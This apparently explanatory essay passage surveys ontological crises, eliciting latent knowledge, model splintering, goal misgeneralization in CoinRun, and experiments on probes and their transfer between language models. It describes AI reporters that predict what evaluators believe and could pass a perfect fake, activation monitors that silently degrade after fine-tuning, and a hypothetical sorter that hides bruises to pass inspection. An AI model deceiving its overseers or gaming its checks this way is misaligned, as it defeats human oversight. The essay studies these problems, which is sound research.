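Even when all the feedback is correct, training can produce an agent that predicts a person's judgments instead of reporting the truth. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of computer code as correct or faulty and gets every training example right, but would miss some subtle faults in other code. An agent that reports faults honestly and one that predicts the engineer's verdict both get perfect scores in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that doesn't favor one agent over another when they score equally well may produce either.

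The title overstates the result. The theorem shows that such a method can't guarantee honesty, but not how often it would produce a dishonest agent. It also doesn't cover methods that do have a preference, such as a working regularizer or one based on the agent's internal computations. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that a solution would probably need to go beyond behaviour, so they turned to regularizers.

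Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch. This helps separate mismatch from another difficulty in the SmartVault, that an agent can learn to report what its evaluators would believe even when it shares their ontology completely. Solving ontology identification would therefore not by itself solve ELK. Friedl and colleagues also don't say what an honest answer would be when the question concerns a variable that the agent's model doesn't contain.

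*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) tries to get more out of training on behaviour. A language model learns during training to respond to evaluators of varying quality, and its operators then ask it for the response that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This might work well if quality improves in a regular way that the model can extend. But the training data contain no ideal evaluator, and a model could fit the data equally well by treating "ideal" as "a very careful human", who would still accept a perfect fake.

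The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since tried to avoid translation altogether. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* seeks to explain a predictor's pattern of predictions in terms of its weights and inputs. One predictor might keep forecasting a diamond on camera because its model contains a diamond that stays put, while another might make the same forecast for a more complicated reason. If engineers could explain the forecasts in ordinary cases, they could treat a plan as suspect whenever the camera was going to show a diamond for some other reason. They would not need to find "diamond" in the predictor's ontology, but they would need a method that could tell ordinary reasons from unusual ones in any ontology.

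## Whether these are one problem or several

Stuart Armstrong, who in 2011 ranked the ways an ontological crisis could go wrong, came to think that a single difficulty underlies most problems in AI safety, including distribution shift. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), he places all the cases on a continuum, from whether a car painted a new colour is still a car to changes of ontology, where it may be quite unclear what to do.

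Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for the difficulty that arises when the concepts used to state a goal stop working because a new model of the world has replaced the old one. *Reward Splintering for AI Design* explains why this should be common. Most labels, such as "happiness" or "human being", stand for a bundle of features that usually occur together, and a label splinters when they no longer do. "Bruised", for example, combines a blow, broken cell walls and brown flesh. Armstrong remarked that cure-alls cure nothing, and was wary of how much seemed to fit his idea.

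### A model in three parts

Armstrong writes a model as M = (F, E, Q) in *Generalised models*, a series of posts that began in 2020. F is the set of features the model uses. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is meant to hold. Q gives the probability of some features given others. For a gas, F might contain pressure, volume, temperature and amount, E might cover ordinary conditions, and Q would be the ideal gas law.

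A new model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) refines M if it covers the same environments and predicts at least as well. A projection q connects the two by sending new environments to the old ones they match. The van der Waals equation, for example, adds a feature for the space that a gas's own molecules take up, and q simply drops that feature. The old model's litre of gas becomes a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen, and q sends both back to a litre of gas. To compare the models' predictions about old environments A and B, Armstrong computes

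Q*₀(A | B) = Q*(q⁻¹(A) | q⁻¹(B)),

where q⁻¹(A) means all the new environments that q sends to A.

Suppose a reward R gives a number to each old environment. A refactoring of R is a reward R* on the new environments that satisfies

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every new environment e* that q covers. This is de Blanc's U∘φ, with a map that sends each new state to exactly one old state. But de Blanc's φ covers every new state, while q may leave some out. The equation puts no condition on new environments that have no old counterpart, so many refactorings can satisfy it. A refinement splinters the reward if several natural refactorings exist and they disagree.

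### Red cubes and blue eggs

Armstrong borrows an example from Yudkowsky, in which a factory handles two kinds of object. "Rubes" are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and "bleggs" are furry blue eggs that glow. An AI's first model has only the features "red" and "smooth", and its reward is the number of red objects. A refined model adds "cube" and "dark". Counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects would now fit the old reward just as well as counting red ones, and so would any mixture

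R* = α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

because a rube has all four features and a blegg has none. For three rubes and two bleggs, every version gives 3. The reward hasn't splintered, even though the AI has learned new features, because the refactorings agree in every environment with a probability above zero.

Then a red, furry cube that stays dark arrives. Counting red objects now gives 4, counting smooth ones gives 3, and an equally weighted mixture of all the versions gives 3.75. One such object among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs is enough to make the versions give different totals.

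The weights can also be negative. In one of Armstrong's examples, the AI learns the reward cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red. This reward is 1 for a rube and 0 for a blegg, so nothing in training would reveal that the weight on red has the wrong sign. An agent with this reward could double its score by painting the rubes blue.

The word "natural" is needed because "count the red objects, except the one that came in this morning" also fits all the old data. If refactorings like that were allowed, every new object would splinter every reward. Armstrong therefore allows only refactorings that are simple in terms of the new features, and concedes that simplicity and disagreement are both matters of degree.

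Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed Armstrong on this. He pointed out that the record of Bitcoin transactions gets longer almost every day, so the world is always in a state nobody has seen before. In principle, someone who wants a high bank balance might want a low one once the record reaches a certain length. Armstrong agreed that models splinter constantly, but he would ignore a reversal like this unless something in the person's behaviour suggested it. That seems reasonable, and people treat ordinary predictions the same way, but his answer relies heavily on human judgement about which features matter.

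The order in which an AI changes environment and learns new features also matters. Suppose an AI that perceives only colour leaves its training environment for a world where colour and shape vary independently, and it keeps counting red objects. When it later learns about shape, its reward still clearly counts red objects. An AI that instead goes straight from the training examples to a model with both features finds two natural refactorings of its reward, one that counts red objects and one that counts cubes. The first AI knows no more than the second about what its programmer wanted, but it no longer sees the ambiguity. Armstrong therefore wants an AI to check each new model against the original training examples rather than its latest version of the reward.

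The strongest part of Armstrong's case for unity is that, after a shift or a change of ontology, several rules can fit the training data equally well and disagree elsewhere. Mainstream researchers call this underspecification. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad use the term for models that are equally accurate on familiar data but differ in other ways, such as their accuracy on unfamiliar data. In Armstrong's notation, a plain shift keeps F and enlarges E, while a change of ontology alters F.

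The shared structure also suggests a use for unlabelled data. Armstrong describes a classifier trained on pictures of a 0 above another 0, or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the classifier could tell the pictures apart by any curve of either digit. Unlabelled pictures of a 0 above a 1 show that the top and bottom can differ, so those are the two candidate features to ask about. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, because the unlabelled pictures don't show which candidate is right.

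The formalism itself is weaker evidence, because two problems can be written in the same notation and still need different solutions. In slides for a talk, Armstrong rated changes of environment as well integrated into his mathematics, but called transitions between models "not so easy to understand". So the formalism handles distribution shift better than the ontological crises he wanted to include. He told AXRP that any change of ontology can be written in the formalism, but added that universal constructions are easy to come by in mathematics and that it might be useful only as a thinking tool.

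### Cats, dogs and the source of the change

Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), replied to Armstrong that the link with distribution shift was weak. His example was a classifier for colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. Its F contains a symbol for every possible picture, along with "cat" and "dog", and its Q gives the probability of "cat" for each picture. Engineers train it only on black cats and white dogs, so it learns to tell them apart by colour. When they then show it white cats and black dogs, it is far outside its training distribution, but its F and Q have not changed.

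Holtman concluded that a distribution shift happens to a system, whereas splintering is something a learning system does to itself. He also suggested that splintering could be said to have two causes, a change in the data and certain updates to the model. Armstrong's definition allows the second reading because it covers cases where either the AI or the people working on it move to a new model. For example, the engineers who know about white cats have a richer model than the one implicit in their training set, even if the classifier's model never changes.

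Holtman also pointed out that in most learning systems, from AIXI to typical deep networks, F never changes and all learning takes place in Q. An analyst can describe any system this way by assigning every change to Q. Whether a network has had an ontological crisis therefore depends partly on what counts as one of its features. If its features are the pixels, which stay the same during training, it can't have one, even though training can change the terms in which an agent predicts and plans.

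Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since insights about one situation might apply to the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. Engineers can guard against a distribution shift by controlling the system's surroundings or detecting changes in them, but they must alter the learning system itself to guard against a harmful update. He agreed that once something has gone wrong, the remedies might be much the same, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong was more interested in what an agent could do for itself while it kept running.

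Holtman advised defining rewards only in terms of features that every later model will keep, such as sensor readings and motor commands. De Blanc had rejected goals of this kind because an agent may tamper with its sensors, a drawback Holtman acknowledges in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*.

### The apple sorter in four situations

If Holtman is right that the causes are separate, each should be able to occur without the other. For a sorter whose goal refers to its own model of the world, there are four combinations:

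| | The sorter keeps its old model | The sorter adopts the cell model |
|---|---|---|
| **The apples stay the same** | Neither: the discard rule works as before | Crisis without shift: the rule refers to "bruised", which the new model lacks |
| **The apples change** | Shift without crisis: more green apples arrive, and the sorter judges them badly | Both: low-enzyme apples arrive, and two translations of "bruised" disagree |

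When more of the apples are green, the sorter's estimate of p is less accurate, but p still means the probability of a bruise. More labelled pictures of green apples would improve the estimate, and nobody has to reconsider the goal.

A crisis without a shift is less familiar, but there is some reason to think it can happen. Glukhov argues in *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property* that modern networks can compute the same function with quite different internal structures. Two sorters could then sort every apple the same way even if only one of them had anything inside it that corresponded to "bruised". Glukhov's argument implies that this can happen, but not how often. A drift detector that only compares inputs would miss a change from one sorter to the other.

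This case also shows that an ontological crisis can occur without splintering. The sorter is in a crisis because its goal is undefined until someone chooses between broken walls and browning. But both translations classify every apple likely to come down the belt the same way, so the reward hasn't splintered by Armstrong's formal definition. The sorter could use either translation without harm until the low-enzyme apples arrived.

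A classifier only receives apples, but an agent that can act may cause a distribution shift itself. If the sorter had settled on browning as its test for damage and could spray the fruit, it could treat burst apples with an antioxidant to keep them pale, then pack them as sound. Armstrong had this in mind when he described gains in capability as a cause of splintering. If an agent that plans has an ontological crisis without a shift, a shift may therefore soon follow.

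When both happen together, the sorter has to decide about an apple with burst cells and pale flesh. Packing it is worth −4 if "bruised" means burst cells and 1 if it means browning. If the sorter gives the burst-cell meaning a probability of r, the expected utility of packing is (1 − r) − 4r = 1 − 5r, so it should discard the apple when r is above one fifth. The same rule applies to an apple it can't see clearly. This supports Armstrong's view that one method can cover both situations. He proposes that an AI become more cautious as its refactorings disagree more, and ask people for help at those points.

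Better evidence about the apple would reduce the uncertainty about whether it is bruised, but no scan could change r. Only the owner can settle what the word was for, and an owner who has never thought about pale bruises would have to decide. Until then, a cautious sorter with r at one half would throw away every such apple, even if the buyer cared only about colour.

### What more labelled data could settle

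The same test separates all four problems:

| | What changes | What stays fixed | Whose terms need translating | Could more labelled data settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept drift | The right answer for a given input | The features, and usually the set of labels | Nobody's | Yes, if the labels follow the new rule |
| Domain adaptation | The distribution of the data, and sometimes the features | The task | Nobody's, unless the features change; then the new sensors' terms into the old | Yes, if the labels come from the target domain |
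| Ontological crisis | The agent's model of the world | The goal as its designers wrote it | The designers' terms into those of the agent's new model | Only if the owner has a view on the disputed cases, or can form one |
| Ontology identification | Nothing has to change | The person's model and the AI's | The AI's terms into the person's | Only for cases that people can check |

Whether labels help depends on which examples they cover. A single low-enzyme apple with the owner's verdict would help the sorter choose between broken walls and browning, while any number of labelled Fuji apples would not. The equivalent in the SmartVault is a perfect fake labelled "not the diamond", but the owner can supply such examples only for fakes that people know how to make.

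Of the four, concept drift is the least like an ontological crisis, because someone usually already knows the new rule, as with the buyer's change of grade. Domain adaptation is more like one when the sensors change and engineers need a map between two sets of terms, but they can still check the result against labels.

The ontology identification problem can arise without any triggering event. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that deep networks can track real regularities and predict reliably while remaining "symbolically misaligned" with the thing they model. If so, a network may need translating as soon as its training ends. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two reasons a programmer might fail to specify diamonds. The programmer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or may know this but be unable to find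 diamonds in the agent's model. New physics causes the first problem, and an unreadable network causes the second.

### Two halves of one problem

Christiano and colleagues say they use "ontology identification" in roughly the same sense as earlier researchers. They study a predictor that has already been trained, while the earlier work considered an agent whose ontology changes as it learns. They call this "mostly a framing difference".

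That is largely right for the sorter just after its upgrade. Its old terms were the owner's terms, so a map between the old model and the new one would also let it answer the inspector. But the sorter still has its old model as a working program and can run both models on the same apples. Nobody has the inspector's model as a program. ARC's engineers would have only a person's answers, which a human simulator can match. The change of framing therefore removes the working copy of the old model that de Blanc's agent had.

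A larger difference is that ARC restricts itself to narrow ELK, which covers only unambiguous cases. These include a robber quickly swapping the diamond for a fake, but not a robber replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years. Christiano and colleagues explicitly set aside model splintering, which they describe as the "other half" of ontology identification because Armstrong starts with a translation that already works in clear cases and asks how to extend it.

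The fake diamond thus belongs to ARC's half, where there is a right answer that the overseers can't see, while carbon-14, chimpanzees and pale bruises belong to Armstrong's, where there may be no right answer until someone decides on one. With a perfect method for ARC's half, the inspector would know exactly which cells had burst and how brown the flesh was, but the owner would still have to decide whether to call that a bruise.

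Erik Jenner, an alignment researcher, has argued for ontology identification as a frame that unifies several problems, though a different set from Armstrong's. One is giving people enough information to compare an AI's plans. Another is using cognitive science to work out what people value, because the results would be in human terms and someone would still have to translate them into the AI's. Jenner once thought this approach might succeed if researchers could model human irrationality well enough, but he became much more sceptical when he noticed the translation step. His other examples are directing an AI towards its own internal concept of human values, checking whether it is thinking about seizing power, and deciding whether an interpretation of a neuron is correct. All of these involve translating between a person's terms and a machine's, and all can arise without a change in the data.

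Jenner didn't claim that his frame was the best way to approach each problem. One participant in the discussion replied that the SmartVault could equally well be described as a problem of human bias, in which the owner wants a real diamond but is too easily impressed by pictures of one. As with Armstrong's formalism, being able to restate a problem in other terms proves little. Jenner's frame was useful beyond that, because using it led him to notice a missing step in a plan he had taken seriously.

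A sceptic compared ontology identification to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. Every working system has to get around these theorems, but thinking about them rarely helps anyone build such a system. Jenner accepted that ordinary training might produce the right translation. But researchers can ignore the no-free-lunch theorems because they have seen learning systems generalise well many times, and he didn't think they had comparable evidence about translation.

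## Controlled experiments on trained models

Jenner thought researchers had little evidence about trained systems' ability to translate concepts, but experiments have since provided some. An experimenter can change the data a model receives, the concepts it uses to represent the world, or its goal. Only a change in concepts can produce an ontological crisis, and the best-known experiments on goal misgeneralization changed only the data.

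### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and pits to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent to repeat whatever earned reward. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. In the tests, it could be anywhere the player could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

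Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck has only lost its skills. To tell the two failures apart, they compare how probable the agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a routine that has none. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it walked to its target's old location. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

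More varied training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. Agents did far better when just 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere.

In one of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, the agent's choice is harder to call a mistake. They rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had rewarded "yellow" and "line" equally, so it gave no basis for calling either choice right, much as the ordinary apples gave no reason to favour broken cell walls over browning.

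The experimenters also examined the two parts of the CoinRun agent, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect. The critic's estimate was high near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. When the experimenters made that wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate peaked just before it. The two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin. De Blanc's method starts from a single utility function written in the agent's own terms, and it isn't clear that this agent had one.

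The experimenters moved the coin or recoloured the line but left the trained network unchanged, so none of these tests changed the agent's model of the world. In Armstrong's terms, the reward splintered, but there was no ontological crisis.

### Extending the goal to new levels

Armstrong later tried to solve CoinRun with concept extrapolation, his term for extending what an agent has learned in training to new situations. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained a standard agent with the coin always on the right. A second agent then explored 50 of the new levels without reward. An algorithm compared pictures from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

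A person could then look at a picture that scored highly under each candidate and pick the right one. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version got no answer from a person and maximised the average of the two candidates. Each agent then played 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
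| Standard | 59.13% |
| Prudent | 65.42% |
| Told which reward was right | 71.70% |

The standard agent's 59% is little evidence of partial success, because an agent that only ever moved right would bump into the coin nearly as often. Armstrong and colleagues therefore measure improvement over that baseline. Their best agent beat it by 16.2 percentage points, while the standard agent beat it by 3.63.

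The agent trained with the new method still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Without a reported score for an agent trained on the same levels with the true reward, it's hard to know how many of those misses came from learning the goal poorly and how many from monsters. The comparison also slightly favours the new method, because the standard agent never trained on the new levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily build on the result.

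Even so, this is a working example of Armstrong's theoretical proposal, an AI that notices when its candidate rewards disagree and asks about the difference. One answer from a person served the same purpose as a single labelled low-enzyme apple. Here too, only the data had changed. The agent saw the same kind of pictures before and after, and it could already represent both "coin" and "right-hand end".

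These early studies demonstrated the problem a few cases at a time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether one can predict from the pipeline how an agent will behave. Many of these pipelines train an agent on a sequence of goals, so the experiment varies both the data and the goal. It doesn't vary the agent's representation separately from its training.

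The question takes another form for language-model agents because they can reason in words before acting. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's moves towards a goal in a two-dimensional grid with the best possible moves. The experiments varied grid size, obstacle density and goal structure. The agent did worse on harder grids, but changes that didn't affect difficulty made little difference to its performance.

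Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map from the agent's internal activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes its input. The map showed approximately where the agent and its goal were, and the agent's moves mostly fitted it. After the agent had reasoned, its activations held less information about the layout and more about its next move. So the representation changed while the goal stayed the same. But the experimenters observed this change and didn't impose it, and they measured how well the agent pursued its goal, not whether reasoning could make it pursue a different one.

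### Reading what a model knows

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a reporter translates a model's knowledge or simulates a human judge, so many use probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and estimates, for example, whether a statement is true.

Training a probe usually requires labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids them. It turns each question into a pair of statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average of each group so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, and training minimises

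(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that hedges by giving 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites this result as one of the signs that models often contain relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it.

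The loss would reward any feature that flips between "yes" and "no", including truth and "what most people would say". These two features match on questions most people get right, so a low loss on those questions can't show which one the probe has found.

Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained probes on prompts without Bob, then tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best probe recovered 89% of the AUROC that the models' own answers lost when Bob appeared, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on.

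This result is encouraging for cases where a model represents one answer internally but outputs another. The experiment changed what the model was supposed to output and left the concepts it uses roughly unchanged. It also used questions whose answers the experimenters already knew, which let them score the probe.

More recent work on newer models suggests that a model's activations hold useful information about its reliability, but that acting on this information has limits. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, gave three models 4,000 factual questions and collected six answers to each. They trained a probe to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether any of the six would be correct. Among questions the models got wrong, the probe did better than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its first word in two of the three models,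 and in all three when refusals to answer were included.

The next experiment used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations as the model runs to push it towards a concept. Steering towards "unknown" made the models say "I don't know" more often by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points when their wrong answers varied from sample to sample, but by only 5, 4 and 2 points when they consistently repeated the same wrong answer. An overseer would most want help with the consistent errors, because nothing about the answers themselves suggests a problem.

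Steering also did little to bring out facts the model had failed to give. When one of the sampled answers was right but the model's main answer was wrong, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of cases in the three models, while pushing in a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that steering had nudged answers that were nearly tied.

All these tests use concepts that people have. The questions come with answer keys, and the experimenters understand every answer. The experimenters withheld the overseers' knowledge from the probe during training, but they never gave the model a concept the overseers lacked.

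Friedl and colleagues describe a situation that comes closer. A drone streams its camera pictures and laser measurements to its operator, who receives the same data as the drone's AI but can't make sense of the laser points. The AI may therefore know the shapes of objects that the operator can't make out. This is an illustration, not an experiment, and the operator still knows what a shape is. None of these studies tests the case ARC worries about most, in which the model's own terms may not look like concepts at all. Such a test would be awkward to run, because someone has to know the right answers to mark it.

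### Changing the model under a probe

Some experiments change the representation while holding the data and the question fixed. In the simplest, researchers train a probe on a model and then update the model. Companies routinely make such updates when they compress a model to make it cheaper to run or fine-tune it for a new use.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests the model should refuse. The study then updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes again on the same prompts. It covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training sample, and counted a fall of 0.05 or more in AUROC as a large drop.

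Compression alone caused large drops in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, caused them in 43%, and fine-tuning a compressed model caused them in 54%. The probe's AUROC fell below 0.7, which Duan treats as no longer usable, in about one in seven of the fine-tuned cases. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases across all updates. Probes for refusals had large drops in 8% of cases, even though some updates had trained the models on refusing.

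The updated models still contained most of the information but encoded it differently. Probes retrained on these models recovered most of the lost accuracy. Duan also realigned the new activations with the old ones without labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it in the set he tested.

That is a real change of terms, and it resembles the case de Blanc's third requirement covers, where the new model is nearly the old one with its states renamed. A map based on structure alone was enough. But a fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the old one, so these changes of representation are about as mild as possible. They are also harder to notice than an ontological crisis, because a stale probe keeps producing scores that get worse, whereas the apple sorter's rule became undefined when "bruised" disappeared.

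### Maps between two models

Replacing one model with another causes bigger changes in representation. Two language models may have activations of different lengths, and even if the lengths match, the corresponding numbers may represent different things. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between two models with the same number of layers and the same activation length, and found that the probes did no better than chance.

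A learned map can fix this. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller and a larger model from the same family on the same text and recorded each model's activations at one layer. They then fitted a map in each direction that multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. They fitted the two maps together to minimise four errors: small to large, large to small, and the round trip starting from either model.

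This is close to de Blanc's procedure, which also adjusted two maps together so that each roughly undid the other. The main difference is that de Blanc compared the structure of two models, while Chen and colleagues had pairs of activations from the same text, like the readings from Hou's forest sensors during their period of overlap.

A round trip from a Gemma model with two billion parameters to one with nine billion and back raised the small model's error at predicting the next word by less than 1%. The round trip from the large model to the small one and back raised the large model's error by 13%. De Blanc's agent in the corridor also lost little going from four cells to five and back, and more going from five to four and back.

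Suppose an engineer has a probe for the old model and wants to use it on the new one. Write h for the activations and w for the probe's weights, so that its score on the old model is w·h_old. If a map estimates the old activations from the new ones as M h_new + b, the score becomes

w·(M h_new + b) = (Mᵀw)·h_new + w·b.

The engineer can therefore apply the old probe to translated activations or use Mᵀw directly as a probe on the new model. For example, if the old probe computes 2a₁ + a₂, and the map estimates a₁ as b₁ + b₂ and a₂ as b₃ − b₁, then substituting gives b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃. The weights (2, 1) on the old activations become (1, 2, 1) on the new ones.

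De Blanc's U∘φ, written φᵀU in matrix notation, is the same calculation. Both formulas use a rule for scoring old states to score each new state by what that state maps to. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that such a transfer can be exact if both models represent the same space of concepts and every concept is a linear function on it.

A steering vector describes a change to the old model's activations, so the engineer uses the old-to-new map, rather than the new-to-old map used for a probe, to find the corresponding change in the new model. De Blanc's utility function scores states, so it corresponds to the probe.

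### How much survives the transfer

Sadeghi and Becker measured how well probes and steering vectors transfer between models from three families, made by Meta, Alibaba and Google. They fitted the maps on 12,800 pieces of ordinary text, without labels for the two concepts tested, truthfulness and sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probe. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the new model's own vector, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

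These percentages somewhat overstate how well the probes carried over. The models' own probes had an AUROC of about 0.97. A carried probe that keeps 85% of the margin above 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.90, so it puts a true and a false example in the wrong order 10% of the time instead of 3%. On a scale that corrects for the ceiling on AUROC, the carried probes kept 65–79%. The contrast with steering is also tentative, because 9 of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

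They also found that the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for steering towards it. At the same level of side effects, the best probe for truthfulness changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as a vector made from the difference between average true and average false examples. This wouldn't matter for an agent like de Blanc's, which plans by scoring outcomes and only needs the scores to be right. A network that acts without planning this way might need both the scores and their effect on its actions to carry over after a change of model.

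In other steering experiments, much of the effect also survives transfer, at least between related models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports moving vectors from smaller Llama models to a larger one, where they had similar effects in most cases. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also describes steering a large model with vectors from a small one. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), translated vectors scored 5.6 points lower on average than a model's own vectors on a measure of how faithfully the output followed the concept. But an average can hide large differences between cases. When Chen and colleagues used steering to change the language of a model's replies, the transferred vectors tended to work either nearly as well as the model's own or hardly at all, depending on the language.

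Bakker and Louizos choose several hundred example texts as anchors and describe each new text by the angle between its activations and those of each anchor. With 300 anchors, any model's activations for a text become 300 numbers, and the nth number always refers to the same anchor. A probe trained on these numbers in one model can therefore run unchanged on another, with no need to fit a map between the models.

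The table shows AUROC for a probe trained on the same model and for one transferred from another model. The transferred probe comes from the source model whose probe did best on the remaining models, so choosing it required no labels from the target.

| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| The right answer, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.962 |
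| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a solution will be correct, MATH | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Another of their tests is close to de Blanc's requirement that a map depend only on structure. They hid which anchor in one model corresponded to which in the other, and tried to match them using only the distances between anchors. They got 20.7% of the matches right, compared with 0.16% by chance, and the probes still kept over 90% of their AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5, so a probe that went from 0.86 to 0.78 would have kept 90% of its AUROC but only about three quarters of its margin over guessing. Keeping that much is still surprising when four out of five anchors are wrongly matched.

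Bakker and Louizos also changed the model and the data at once, as in the apple sorter example with both a new model and new apples. They moved a probe for correct mathematics to a different model and tested it on an easier set of problems, where it reached an AUROC of 0.705. An ordinary probe left on its original model reached only 0.63 on the same problems.

The failures are more informative about ontological crises. When the mathematics probe was moved to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, its AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A probe trained directly on GPT-OSS reached about 0.785, so the model contained the information in some form that the transferred probe didn't detect. Unlike the other models in that test, GPT-OSS routes each word through only some of its parts, but Bakker and Louizos can't say whether this caused the failure. Probes for general-knowledge questions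 transferred well to the same model.

Detecting the failure required labelled examples from GPT-OSS. An engineer who wants to transfer a goal to a new model needs the same kind of check, but labels may not exist for disputed cases such as pale bruises. The successful transfers all involved concepts that both models already represented well, so each concept had a counterpart to map to. These experiments change the representation, as an ontological crisis does, but none of them includes an agent that pursues what the probe measures.

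### Systems that revise their own categories

Another group of experiments changes the list of categories during learning. In *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin et al., 2022), each new period replaces broad labels with finer ones, as when "dog" becomes a list of breeds. For the same effort, labelling new pictures worked far better than relabelling old ones, as long as the training method could also use the old, coarser labels.

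"Ontology" in their title means the list of labels, which people write. Every fine label belongs to exactly one coarse label, so the map from new terms to old is known in advance. A utility defined on dogs carries over directly to spaniels. Their experiment changes the task, and any change inside the classifier is a side effect of learning the new labels.

OPINE-World, which plays unfamiliar games, is the system that comes closest to an ontological crisis. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no instructions. The player sees only coloured pixels and has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do, and what the goal is. Later levels can add new objects and rules.

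OPINE-World uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to build three linked descriptions of the game. The first is in plain English and can include guesses and open questions. The second is a Python program that predicts the result of each action, so that the system can plan. The third is a table that counts what has happened to each type of object after each action.

The table can indicate that the system's categories are wrong. The games are deterministic, so the same action on the same type of object in the same circumstances should always have the same effect. If the effects are mixed, the system is probably failing to distinguish two things. Suppose the player has tried to move right ten times, and moved six times but stayed put four times. The system adds 1 to each count, which gives probabilities of 7/12 and 5/12, and computes the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that here runs from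 0 to 1. The entropy is 0.98, close to the value of 1 for a fair coin toss.

It then looks for a distinction that separates the two outcomes. If the four failures all happened next to a wall, splitting the row by "is there a wall on the right?" gives one row with six moves and another with four failures. Their entropies are 0.54 and 0.65, and the average, weighted by the number of attempts, is 0.59. The entropy has fallen by 0.39, well over the 0.05 minimum that Courtis and colleagues set for adopting a new distinction.

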